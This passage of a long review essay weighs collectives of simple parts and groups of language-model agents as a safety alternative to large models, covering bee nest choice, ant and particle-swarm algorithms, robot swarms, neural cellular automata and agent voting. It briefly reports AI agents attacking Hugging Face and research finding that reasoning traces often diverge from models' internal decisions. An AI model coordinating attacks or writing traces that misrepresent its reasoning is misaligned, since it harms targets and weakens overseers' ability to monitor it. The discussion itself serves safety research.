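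The biologist Michael Levin extends the idea from minds to bodies. According to *All intelligence is collective intelligence* (Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues, 2023), he treats each cell as a modest problem-solver and defines intelligence as skill in finding a way through a space of possibilities. The space may be physical, or it may be the range of shapes a body could take. A salamander's cells solve the second kind of problem when they regrow a lost leg and stop at the right size. Cells probably coordinate partly through electrical signals. Levin argues that joining a body lets cells respond to events farther away in space and time than any of them could detect alone.

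A third version concerns the neocortex, the outer part of the mammalian brain. In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that it consists of one small unit, the cortical column, repeated many times. *The Generalist Brain Module* (Kvalsund and Lepperød, 2025) contrasts these columns, which are generalists whose roles depend on the signals they receive, with the specialist agents in Minsky's theory. Jeff Hawkins later proposed that each column learns its own models of whole objects and that the columns reach a consensus. For example, columns receiving signals from different fingertips could each recognise a cup and settle on that answer together. The theory remains disputed, as some neuroscientists argue that the column serves no particular purpose and others question how alike the columns are.

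Falandays and colleagues take the argument to its limit. They find interaction, self-organisation and useful group behaviour in insect colonies, bodies, brains and cultures, and ask what "individual intelligence" can then mean. They conclude that individuality is a matter of degree. Some slime moulds live as separate cells, then gather into something like a body, where many of them stop reproducing. A human brain is near the high end of this scale because its parts have become exceptionally dependent on one another.

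By this standard a monolithic model is also a collective, because its artificial neurons can do almost nothing alone. This weakens one premise of the safety case for collectives. Every neuron in a dangerous model is too limited to do harm by itself, so limited parts are not enough to make the whole safe. Drexler could reply that people can state what each of his services is for and test it before connecting it to the others, whereas nobody designs an artificial neuron for a stated purpose. The safety case would then depend on how well people can separate and examine the parts, not on whether the system is called a collective.

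### How honeybees choose a nest

Honeybee swarms offer a detailed comparison between a collective and a brain. In spring, several thousand workers leave the hive with their queen and hang in a cluster while a few hundred of the oldest bees search for a new home. A scout that finds a promising hole returns and performs a waggle dance that indicates its location. Scouts dance more for better sites, although individual bees vary a great deal. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves. Each bee dances less after every return visit, so support for a site fades unless new scouts start dancing for it. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out that most scouts that visit a site visit only one. The swarm can therefore choose the best site even though few bees have compared sites.

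Scouts also work against rival sites. A scout that supports one site may butt her head against a bee dancing for another and give a short buzz, known as a stop signal. Each signal makes the dancer more likely to stop. To find out who was stopping whom, biologists took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest holes and offered each two identical boxes. They painted the visiting scouts pink at one box and yellow at the other. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts of the other colour and 24 from scouts of their own.

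The swarm settles its choice when enough scouts support one site to form a quorum. After that, the dancers on the island received 185 signals from scouts of the other colour and 210 from scouts of their own. The signals now quieted every dancer, which helps gather the scouts before the swarm flies off.

*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a study of whether colonies obey laws that psychologists found in human perception, gives a mathematical model of the contest. Suppose the two sites are equally good. Let A and B be the shares of scouts committed to each site, and U the share committed to neither. Support for the first site then changes at the rate:

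γU + ρUA − αA − βAB

The first term counts scouts that discover the site on their own, and the second counts scouts that dancers recruit. The third counts supporters that lose interest, and the last counts supporters that the rival side stops. The equation for the second site is the same with A and B exchanged.

The last term shows how a small lead can grow. Suppose the first site has 30% of the scouts, the second has 20%, and β is 0.5 per hour. Stop signals then remove supporters from each site at a rate of 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 3% of all scouts per hour. This is 10% of the larger group and 15% of the smaller one. Independent discovery adds equal numbers to both groups, which is a larger proportional gain for the smaller one. Recruitment and loss of interest change both groups in the same proportion. The ratio between the groups therefore grows whenever stop signals remove more bees from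 each site than discovery adds.

The model predicts that a swarm with too few stop signals will stay deadlocked between equal sites. With enough stop signals, it settles on one at random, as the ants did when their two branches were equally long. If one site is sufficiently better, the swarm should choose it.

*On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies* (Marshall, Dornhaus and colleagues, 2009) compared such choices with models of decisions in the primate brain, such as when a monkey judges which way a pattern of dots is moving. In both cases, separate populations gather evidence for rival options until one reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes the decision slower but more accurate. Under certain conditions, the brain models decide as quickly as possible for a given error rate, and Marshall and colleagues showed that insect colonies might too.

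The biologists who ran the island experiment later found that an earlier model, in which bees persuade rivals to switch sides directly, deadlocks over equally good sites if support fades even slightly. Stop signals avoid this problem, and they resemble the way rival groups of neurons suppress one another in a standard brain model. So the bees' actual mechanism is more brain-like than the earlier model's, but the earlier result about optimal decisions doesn't automatically apply to it.

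*The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) shows that a large, well-mixed population of bees that blindly copy one another can behave mathematically like one agent learning by trial and error. The bees' separate estimates of a site's quality act as that agent's rewards, although no individual bee in the model learns from rewards.

Colonies and brains do differ in some ways. According to a summary of Marshall's research project from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, a colony must go out and collect information, whereas some brain models assume that evidence arrives at a steady rate. Brains sometimes have to search too, for instance when deciding where to look. A more important difference for safety is that observers can see more of what happens in a colony. The biologists on the island identified the sender of 98% of the stop signals they recorded, which nobody can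 do for the signals in a working brain. Stopping a colony also differs from stopping a brain, because a brain's neurons all depend on one blood supply, while scouts may be spread over several square kilometres.

The same limit applies to artificial systems. *Computing Networks* (Gershenson, 2018) describes neural networks and ant-inspired algorithms in one mathematical framework. A neural network learns by changing the strength of its connections, and an ant algorithm by changing the scent on its trails, with evaporation acting somewhat like forgetting. Gershenson offers the framework as an aid to understanding and does not expect it to produce better algorithms. An engineer can see which route the ants favour in a small ant algorithm by reading the scent on each trail, but reading a large language model's billions of connection strengths one by one reveals very little.

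### Several voices in one model

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) applies the first claim to language models. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before answering. The team gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as logic, mathematics and science to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. They then used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to look for passages in the working that resembled conversation. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1 was about 34 percentage points more likely than a chat model built from the same base to ask a question and then answer it, and 21 points more likely to shift to another viewpoint.

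Gemini also divided the reasoning among imagined speakers. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote a sentence about hatred, Gemini found seven voices, including one that suggested wordings and another that objected to added ideas. It found only one in the chat model's reasoning. To check these judgements, the team gave Gemini 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It attributed 82% of the words correctly when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check didn't test how often Gemini would find several voices in one person's writing. It might find them in an essay whose author raises objections and answers them.

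The team then altered the internal activity of a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They chose a pattern linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", and tested its effect on 1,024 number puzzles. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be done with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the pattern raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Amplification also produced more questions and disagreements in the model's working. However, randomly chosen conversational patterns gave accuracy only about four percentage points higher than random non-conversational ones, so much of the gain probably came from this particular pattern and not from conversation in general.

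In a third experiment, the team trained a small model on the puzzles, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, though neither was rewarded. Examples of dialogue also helped small models learn. After 40 steps of training, a model first trained on dialogues solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for one first trained on monologues. These experiments used small models and simple tasks, but they make it more likely that the conversational style contributes to performance.

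Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. It is also uncertain whether the reasoning happens in the written debate. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that writing out the working may help by giving a model more computation or by organising its hidden activity. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared when a model internally settled on an answer with when the answer appeared in its text. Across nine models, the two agreed on only 61.9% of steps.

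The voices in a transcript may therefore not be the parts of the model that produce its answer. In a group of separate agents, messages do carry information between agents, and an operator can block a message or remove an agent. An operator cannot remove the objecting voice from DeepSeek-R1 in the same way, because the same parameters produce all the voices. However, shutting down that one model stops all of them.

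### Swarms, tribes and human text

The second claim starts from the data language models were trained on. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that past leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. For example, writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member could. On this view, AI continues the pattern by putting human social intelligence into machines, so research on human teams should guide the design of groups of agents.

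Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, makes the more practical argument that treating agents as human-like better predicts what they will do. Goedecke compares this to saying that Amazon "wants" something, which can be useful even if no employee wants it and the company has no mind of its own.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, the psychologist Michael Morris (2026) argues that some groups of agents have gone beyond swarming. A tribe has a pool of common knowledge that holds it together, which Morris traces to three human habits. People copy their peers, which creates norms; emulate respected members, which creates shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices; and preserve the ways of the past, which creates lasting institutions. Morris finds similar behaviour among the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging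 Face in July 2026, pointing to their shared commands, sacrifices of computing budgets and identity badges.

Morris notes that a few compromised members can mislead a whole swarm because each member follows its neighbours. A group that checks whether its members belong should be harder to infiltrate.

Morris is right that these agents, with their shared message board, were not a swarm in the strict sense, but neither were the earlier systems with lead agents that he calls swarms. His evidence for "tribe" may have a simpler explanation. Any group that exchanges messages and has impersonators has a reason to check identities, and computer networks did so long before language models existed. The badges show that the agents solved a problem that human groups also face, but not that they did so through anything like a tribal instinct.

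Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, addressed the dispute by building language-model versions of two classic swarm algorithms with Swarm, an OpenAI framework for connecting agents. In the first test, a language model worked out the movements of three boids from written instructions, with a separate prompt for each of the three flocking rules. Thirty short trials took nearly 18 minutes, about 300 times as long as ordinary code. The boids also kept together and avoided one another less well than with ordinary code.

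In the second test, simulated ants chose between a short and a long path over 18 rounds. By the last phase, the language-model ants took the short path every time, compared with 73% of the time with the ordinary algorithm. However, the prompt for the language-model ants included instructions to explore early and later favour the path with the better balance of scent and distance. The ordinary algorithm reached about 98% when it ran for 200 rounds, and even 500 rounds of it took far less time than the language-model version.

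Rahman and colleagues conclude that the language-model versions keep the local interaction, decentralisation and emergence of a classical swarm but fail on scalability. The scalability result is clear, but three boids are too few to show much about emergence in a large group. The prompts also listed the other boids and told the model to consider those within a certain radius, so each boid's restriction to local information depended partly on the model following that instruction. The study shows that language models are an inefficient way to imitate ants, but it doesn't settle whether agents doing ordinary work in large groups behave like swarms.

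The ant test also casts doubt on the idea that training on human text ensures human-like behaviour. Under an earlier prompt, the language-model ants did not explore at all, while under the final one they divided their early choices almost evenly. Both sets of ants used a model trained on human text, so the difference came from their instructions and the information they received. Groups of agents may also behave differently from human groups because an owner can copy one agent many times and send every copy the same message at once.

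Goedecke's main example is the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened, and explaining a known event is easier than predicting a new one. A better test would ask people to forecast how an unfamiliar group of agents will behave, some by imagining human teams and others by studying the agents' prompts and rewards. Even if the human comparison gave better forecasts, that would not show the groups were safe, since human groups form cartels and mobs.

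## What systems of simple parts can do

Collectives of limited parts are an alternative to large general models only if they can do some of the same work. Drexler's services could do a great deal because each one can be highly capable. This section covers only systems of simple parts, such as ant-inspired algorithms, robot swarms and grids of neural cells, which best fit the premise of limited parts but have a narrower record. They do well at searching for good solutions to well-defined problems and at tasks in which the parts are spread out in space.

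### Searching with simulated ants

Marco Dorigo developed ant colony optimisation in the early 1990s. It turns how ants follow trails at a forked bridge into a general search method. A standard test is to find the shortest round trip through a set of places. Twenty places allow about 60 quadrillion round trips, so a program cannot try them all.

Each simulated ant builds a complete trip, one stop at a time. At every stop it chooses among the roads to places it has not yet visited, and the chance that it takes a particular road is:

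Tᵃ × Dᵇ / (the sum of Tᵃ × Dᵇ over all the roads still open to it)

T is the strength of the trail on the road, and D is the road's desirability, usually 1 divided by its length. The powers a and b set how much each one counts. Raising a makes ants more likely to follow earlier ants, while raising b makes them more likely to take the shortest road available at that moment.

When all the ants have finished, the program updates every trail:

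new T = (1 − ρ) × T + (the sum of Q / L over the ants that used the road)

The first term is evaporation, which removes a fraction ρ of the old trail. The second is the scent each ant deposits, where L is the length of the ant's whole trip and Q is a constant. Ants with shorter trips therefore leave more scent on each road they used.

Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit customers A, B and C, and return. Every trail starts at 10, ρ is 0.5 and Q is 60. One ant visits the customers in the order A, B, C, a 10 km trip, and deposits 6 on each road it takes. A second visits them in the order A, C, B, a 12 km trip, and deposits 5 on each.

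| Road | Length (km) | Trail after evaporation | Deposit | New trail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot–A | 2 | 5 | 6 + 5 | 16 |
| A–B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| B–C | 2 | 5 | 6 + 5 | 16 |
| C–depot | 3 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| A–C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B–depot | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

With a set to 1 and b to 2, an ant that has just reached A has a 0.64 chance of going on to B, and so completing the shorter trip, before the update and a 0.66 chance after it. Before the update, the ant favours B only because B is closer than C. If both ants take the shorter trip in the next round, the trail from A to B rises to 17.5, the trail from A to C falls to 5, and the chance becomes 0.86. The same positive feedback led real ants to settle on one branch, but here the deposit depends on the length of the trip, so the feedback tends to favour good solutions.

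The method does not guarantee the best trip, and its strongest versions add a step that improves each ant's trip by swapping roads. Specialised software is better at this problem. By 2006 the program Concorde had helped prove which trip was shortest through 85,900 points. Ant methods have a clearer advantage when the problem changes during the search, because evaporation lets the trails adjust. In 1998 Gianni Di Caro and Dorigo used simulated ants to route traffic through a model communication network, and the ants outperformed several standard routing methods.

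### Particle swarms

Particle swarm optimisation suits problems in which the answer is a set of numbers, such as the settings of a machine. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart introduced it in 1995, after experimenting with simulated bird flocks. Each particle is one candidate answer that moves through the range of possible answers. In the standard version, a particle changes its velocity v and then its position x at every step:

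new v = w × v + c₁ × r₁ × (p − x) + c₂ × r₂ × (g − x)

new x = x + new v

The first term keeps the particle moving in its current direction, and w sets how strongly. The second pulls it back towards p, the best position it has found. The third pulls it towards g, the best position any particle in its group has found. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the two pulls, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, which keep the particles from all moving alike.

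Suppose a bakery is looking for the best oven temperature. One particle is at 230°C and moving down by 10 degrees a step. Its own best result was at 220°C, and the group's best was at 200°C. If w is 0.7, both constants are 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.4 and 0.6, the three terms are −7, −6 and −27. They add up to −40, so the particle moves to 190°C. Overshooting the best known temperature is useful because the true optimum may be below 200°C.

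If g is the best position found by the whole swarm, every particle uses information from the entire group, so the method is not a swarm in the strict sense. Versions where particles share results with only a few neighbours are closer to one. They usually converge more slowly but are less likely to settle on a mediocre answer.

### Robots that form and recognise shapes

Robots have to cope with collisions, lost messages and faulty motors, so they are a harder test than simulated ants. In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University had 1,024 robots arrange themselves into a star and the letter K. These robots, called Kilobots, are a few centimetres across, move on vibrating legs and exchange infrared messages with their neighbours. According to the Wyss Institute's *A self-organizing thousand-robot swarm*, the robots have trouble moving in a straight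 line, and only a few earlier swarms had exceeded 100 robots.

Four robots mark the starting point, and every other robot receives a picture of the target shape. Robots on the outside of the crowd crawl along its edge until they reach the starting point. Each robot calculates its position from its distances to at least three robots with known positions. It then moves around the growing shape and stops when it is about to leave the outline or meets a settled robot in the same layer. Each of the two shapes took about 12 hours. The team proved mathematically that these behaviours produce the right shape. Real robots stall and push one another, however, so the program also lets neighbours detect these faults and work around them.

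Once the Kilobots had their instructions, they arranged themselves into a shape without any steering. However, people had given every robot a picture of the finished shape, which no termite has.

Cazenille, Lobato-Dauzier and colleagues (2024), in *Hearing the shape of an arena with spectral swarm robotics*, set the reverse problem, in which robots must identify the shape of the space they are in. *Science Robotics* published the final version in October 2026. The robots have no map, camera or wall sensor. Each holds a number, and at every step it moves that number towards its neighbours' numbers:

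new s = s + k × (the sum of each neighbour's number minus s)

Differences between the robots' numbers fade the way heat evens out in a metal plate. The robots first adjust their numbers so that the average is zero. After some initial irregularity, each number shrinks towards zero at a steady exponential rate, λ₂, which depends on how well connected the whole network is. A robot can measure λ₂ using only its own record, because the logarithm of its number's size falls in a straight line with slope −λ₂. If the number halves in 10 units of time, for example, λ₂ is about 0.07.

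In a disk, messages can take many routes and differences fade about ten times as fast as in a ring. The robots average their estimates with their neighbours', move about and repeat, then pick the closest match from a list of known shapes. In simulations with seven shapes, the robots identified every arena correctly with one combination of robot numbers and communication range, and were right 86% of the time with another.

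More communication did not always help. The method worked best when each point in the arena lay within range of about 17 robots on average. The swarm broke into disconnected groups when the number was far lower, and when it was far higher, every robot had so many neighbours that all the arenas looked alike. For robots with a range of 85 mm in an arena of half a square metre, the best swarm size would be about 370.

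The physical test used only two shapes, a disk and a ring. Łysoń (2026), in *25 robotów zaczęło gadać*, reports that 25 Kilobots identified the shape correctly in 22 of 30 trials. Guessing would do that well less than 1% of the time. A swarm of 25 Pogobots, newer robots that communicate at least 30 times as fast, was right in all 30. Both swarms chose from a list of shapes, so neither could have described a room whose shape wasn't on the list.

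*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2026) returns to the honeybees' problem of choosing the best of several options. It compares a rule like the bees' stop signal with one under which very simple robots switch directly to a rival option. Direct switching reliably found the best option until the team added influences on robots' opinions that did not come from other robots. With those influences, direct switching often ended in deadlock, while the bee-like rule reached decisions faster.

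Some recent systems that look like swarms rely partly on central control. *Tiny robot boats build floating structures* (Gordon, 2026) describes FloatForm, a set of small boats from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that join into larger structures. *Bio-Inspired Miniature Robot Boats Use Hybrid Control to Form Reconfigurable Aquatic Swarms* (Nandi, 2026) reports that the boats combine onboard control with some central planning. Other systems have no leader but do little that resembles a task. *Sans aucune règle, 37 petits robots finissent par bouger à l'unisson* (Adrien, 2026) describes 37 linked robots that start out moving in a disordered way and end up sharing a rhythm.

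### Growing a pattern from one cell

The standard example of a neural cellular automaton comes from *Growing Neural Cellular Automata* (2020), by Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues, including Michael Levin. They trained a grid of cells to grow a small picture, such as a lizard, from a single cell.

Each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth marks whether it is alive. The other 12 have no fixed meaning, so training can put them to any use, somewhat as living cells use chemical signals. At each step, a cell does the following:

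1. It measures how steeply each of the 16 numbers changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the 3 × 3 block around it. Together with its own state, this gives it 48 numbers.
2. It passes the 48 numbers through the shared neural network, which has about 8,000 parameters and returns a change to each of the cell's 16 numbers.
3. It applies the change with a chance of one in two and otherwise waits. The grid therefore needs no shared clock.
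4. It resets to zero if neither it nor any neighbour is sufficiently alive, so empty parts of the grid stay empty.

To train the network, the team ran the grid for between 64 and 96 steps and compared the result with the target picture. They then used backpropagation through time, a standard method that traces the error back through all the steps to find how each parameter contributed to it. Since every cell uses the same network at every step, one small adjustment to the network changes how the whole grid behaves.

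When the team ran the first lizards for longer than in training, some died out and others kept growing, because the training had rewarded the right picture only at one moment. The team therefore kept a pool of 1,024 grids and used finished patterns as starting points for further training, which taught the cells to hold a pattern and to repair a poor one.

Some of these patterns regrew missing pieces, although the team had not trained them to. To make the regrowth reliable, the researchers erased random circles from some of the patterns during training. The resulting lizards recovered from much heavier damage, including rectangular cuts that had never appeared in training. No cell held a copy of the picture or directed the repair. But the training process used the whole picture to correct every cell, so this kind of system is decentralised only after training ends.

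The same design also works in physical objects. Hutson, in *These smart bricks know what object they make up*, describes cubes that exchange messages with adjacent cubes until they agree on which of seven objects they form, such as a boat, a chair or a guitar. In simulation, the cubes were right 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the object, and often still succeeded with 15% of the cubes missing. Structures of up to 197 real bricks were right every time. The bricks agreed without help from an outside computer. According to *Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (2025), an earlier version of the study, they connected to a wireless network only after 60 rounds of classification, to upload their records.

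Even simpler parts can reach agreement. Singh (2026), in *Communication Heterogeneity and Collective Consensus in Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a ring of 50 cells to decide whether more of them had started with a 1 or a 0. Each cell received information only from its two neighbours, and all the cells used the same neural network of about 2,200 parameters. Singh then made one block of cells misread messages from the rest. The ring usually still reached agreement but took longer, and the delay grew with the size of the ring. Cells trained with such mismatches were largely unaffected by them.

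### Mazes, Sudoku and the ARC puzzles

Growing a picture and taking a vote are modest achievements compared with what language models do, so researchers have tried neural cellular automata on reasoning puzzles, especially the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-NCA* (2025) describes what its authors believed was the first attempt to do this with neural cellular automata. It solved 12.9% of a subset of 262 puzzles, using a separately trained automaton for each. *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* (2025), another early attempt, reports that successful solutions were often compact and unexpectedly robust.

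Progress since then has been fast. In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues at Google reached 48.8% on the first version of ARC with two guesses per puzzle. They also tested mazes and Sudoku, and compared the results with those of other small models built for such puzzles, most of which let every part of the grid exchange information with every other part.

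| Task | Neural cellular automaton (parameters) | Comparison model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes of 201 × 201 squares, after training on 9 × 9 | 100% (10,000) | DeepThink: 74.0% (784,000) |
| Sudoku with fewer clues than in training | 98.5% (160,000) | AKOrN: 89.5% (3 million) |
| Extremely hard Sudoku | 92.7% (603,000) | PTRM: 98.8% (5 million) |
| ARC puzzles, two guesses | 48.8% (3.5 million) | LoopViT: 60.1% (3.8 million) |

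The automaton solved mazes with about 500 times the area of those used in training, without any further training. Its cells explore all the corridors at once, then send a wave back from each dead end that erases the false path. The rule is the same in a maze of any size. The cells also recovered when the team wiped patches of the grid partway through a solution.

Local communication is slow because information moves only one cell per step. The large mazes took up to 13,000 steps, compared with 2,000 for DeepThink, but each step took so little computation that the total was much lower. On ARC, however, the automaton used about 30 times as much computation as the smallest LoopViT model and scored 11 points lower. It ran each puzzle 3,264 times and chose its answer by vote.

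The automaton also needed help from outside the grid to solve ARC puzzles. The team first trained it on many generated examples of similar puzzles, then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples, and gave every cell a learned code for the puzzle it was working on. It is therefore far from a general reasoner, which could start on an unfamiliar problem without this preparation. For comparison, a preview version of OpenAI's language model o3 scored 75.7% on a separate set of ARC puzzles in December 2024, and could also write software and answer questions about law.

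### Ten minutes against two hundred

Samadi and Schuppert (2025) make a stronger claim in *Flexible Swarm Learning May Outpace Foundation Models in Essential Tasks*. They argue that collectives of small specialised agents can outperform foundation models, which are large models trained on very broad data, at some important tasks. In their view, a single model of a complicated system needs a great deal of new data when conditions change, while small agents should need less because each depends on only a few measurements.

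Their test uses a simulated intensive-care patient whose lungs begin to fail halfway through a 12-hour record. The task is to forecast the patient's blood oxygen level one minute ahead. One agent covers ventilation, another the passage of oxygen from the lungs into the blood, and a third the blood that passes through the lungs without picking up oxygen. The agents are simple forecasting programs, not language models, and a supervisor combines their forecasts.

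After the change, particle swarm optimisation selects which of 13 measurements each agent receives and which agents share their forecasts. The search tests roughly 900 of about 35 trillion possible arrangements. Samadi and Schuppert report that the network recovered its accuracy with about 10 minutes of new data, while a single model needed about 200 minutes.

The comparison does not support the claim in the title, because none of the models tested was a foundation model. The single model, the three agents and the supervisor all used boosted decision trees, a common method for small tables of data, so the test compared two ways of arranging small models.

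The arrangement also had advantages over the single model. The search adjusted the network's structure to perform well on data from after the change, while the paper describes tuning the single model only on data from before it. If the single model then learned from all the data, about 360 old readings would have outnumbered 10 new ones, which could explain its slow response. A simple remedy, such as giving recent readings more weight, might have closed much of the gap.

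The simulator computes blood oxygen from ventilation, oxygen transfer and blood that bypasses oxygenation, and the designers divided the agents along the same lines. The network therefore began with a correct outline of how the simulated patient worked. The result may support building medical knowledge into a model, but it does not show that decentralisation caused the faster recovery.

The paper's theory also concerns a diverse swarm of such networks that learn from one another, but the experiment tested one network under a supervisor, and the only swarm in it was the search algorithm. The paper gives no error figures for the two systems, so the 10 and the 200 are based on how closely the forecast curves in a chart follow the patient's oxygen level. A fairer test would let both systems retune on the same new data, report their errors over many simulated patients, and then repeat the comparison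 with real patients.

### Animal names and missing breadth

Critics have questioned how much of this field is new. In *Metaheuristics—the metaphor exposed* (2015), the operations researcher Kenneth Sörensen objected to the many search methods named after animals and natural processes. An author would describe a creature's behaviour, turn it into an algorithm with its own vocabulary and present the result as an invention. One of Sörensen's examples is harmony search, which imitates musicians improvising. Another researcher had shown that it was a special case of a method several decades older once the musical terms were removed.

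Christian Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Thomas Stützle later examined six popular methods named after grey wolves, moths, whales, fireflies, bats and antlions. They rewrote each one in ordinary mathematical language and found that its components repeated ideas from earlier methods, especially particle swarm optimisation. Dorigo's involvement suggests that the critics do not object to inspiration from animals as such. His own ant colony optimisation turned a specific mechanism, trails that strengthen and evaporate, into a method that others could analyse.

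This criticism means that the large number of animal-inspired algorithms is poor evidence that swarms are becoming more capable. It does not show that swarm methods fail, since a renamed algorithm works as well as the original.

A more serious problem for the safety proposal is that no ant algorithm, robot swarm or neural cellular automaton has shown general ability in language or reasoning. Every success in this section came from a system built or trained for one kind of task. Large language models have broader abilities and also consist of simple artificial neurons, but those neurons work in step, and a single operation can pass information between distant parts of a text. Their breadth is therefore little evidence that systems whose parts use only local information could be as general.

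Defenders of the approach mostly reply that it has advantages other than breadth, such as adaptability. In *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning* (2022), David Ha and Yujin Tang surveyed ways to bring ideas from collectives into mainstream neural networks. They argued that ordinary networks often fail when conditions differ from those in training, while networks made of many similar, locally interacting units can adapt. In one of their own experiments, an agent made of such units kept playing a video game after the researchers shuffled the pieces of the screen.

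Sebastian Risi, senior author on the smart bricks study, made a similar case in a 2021 essay on self-organising AI. He argued that nature's collectives are robust in ways engineered systems are not, and that modern training methods can find the local rules that earlier researchers struggled to write by hand. In Hutson's article, Risi describes the appeal of machines that build themselves as "local self-organization where you don't have one failure point".

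The repaired lizards, incomplete cube structures and damaged mazes support the claim about robustness. They also support Risi's point about training, since nobody wrote those rules by hand. They do not yet show that a strictly local system can be both robust and broadly capable. Etcheverry and colleagues suggest that future versions might add a few long-range connections to speed up communication between distant cells. That could make the grids more capable, but each cell would then depend on more than its immediate surroundings.

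## What groups of language models can do that one cannot

Language models have the breadth that ant algorithms and neural cellular automata lack, so each member of a group can usually attempt the whole task alone, and the group doesn't need to build general ability out of limited parts. A group may do better than one model because its members can work in parallel and correct one another. It also tends to use far more computing power than a single agent, which could improve the results even if the members never communicated.

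### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, several agents answer the same question separately and a program counts their votes. In a debate, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A lead agent can also divide a task among helpers and combine their results. Agents can work without a leader by sharing a message board or code repository, where each looks for useful work and leaves its results for the others.

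| Arrangement | Contact between agents | Who combines the work | Decentralised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attempts with a vote | None | A counting program | Yes, apart from the count |
| Debate | Each agent usually reads all the others | A vote, or one agent | Yes, unless one agent decides |
| Lead agent with helpers | Helpers report to the lead agent | The lead agent | No |
| Peers with a shared board or code store | Posts, files and changes to them | The peers | Yes, if no agent assigns the work |

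Even the decentralised arrangements are rarely swarms in the strict sense, because agents that vote do not interact and agents in the other arrangements can usually see the whole group's work. Agents working on a large codebase come closest to a swarm if each reads only the files near its own task.

### Why shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose five agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three agents are. There are ten ways to choose which three are right and five ways to choose which four, so the chance is:

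10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84

If eleven agents made errors independently and were each right 70% of the time, the majority would be right 92% of the time. But voting helps only if the agents are right more often than not. If five such agents were each right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time.

Real models do not err independently, because copies of one model share its faults. Suppose each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but all the agents make the same mistake on some fraction of questions and err independently on the rest.

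| Share of questions that mislead every agent | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 92% |
| 10% | 83% | 88% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 30% | 70% | 70% |

In the third row, adding more agents cannot raise the result above 80%. In the last row, the agents share all their errors, so voting does not improve the result.

In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) tested a similar idea with numerical estimates. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate eight quantities, such as the number of units of blood donated each day. Each model answered each question 30 times, and a fourth set combined ten answers from each model. They call this "artificial swarm intelligence", although they averaged the answers without letting the models interact.

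Averaging reduced the error in 31 of 32 comparisons, but it could not have increased it in any of them, because the error of an average can never exceed the average of the individual errors. The size of the reduction is more informative. Gemini's estimates of blood donations were off by 17% on average, but their mean was off by only 1%, because the high and low guesses nearly cancelled out. When Claude estimated the share price of an unnamed online retailer, averaging left the error unchanged at 22.6%, which can happen only if all 30 guesses fell on the same side of the true price.

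Mixing models helped more consistently with expressing uncertainty than with accuracy. The mixed set had the smallest error on three of the eight questions. For the cost of rebuilding New York's subway, averaging the mixed set's estimates cut the error from 110% to 72%, but the average of Claude's estimates alone was off by 41%. Each model also gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the answer. The averaged range from the mixed set contained the answer on all eight questions, compared with five or six for a single model.

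A group can also judge answers instead of just counting them. *Fortytwo* (Larin, Naumenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a company's system in which models compare one another's answers in pairs and briefly explain their preferences. A statistical model turns the comparisons into a quality score for each answer. In the basic form of this statistical model, an answer that scores 3 should beat one that scores 1 in three comparisons out of four. The system gives more weight to models with good records. It scored 85.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of the same models. But the judging takes extra computing power, and doubling the number of models quadruples the number of comparisons.

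### A test with matched budgets

The broadest comparison of these arrangements comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The team, mostly from Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of group:

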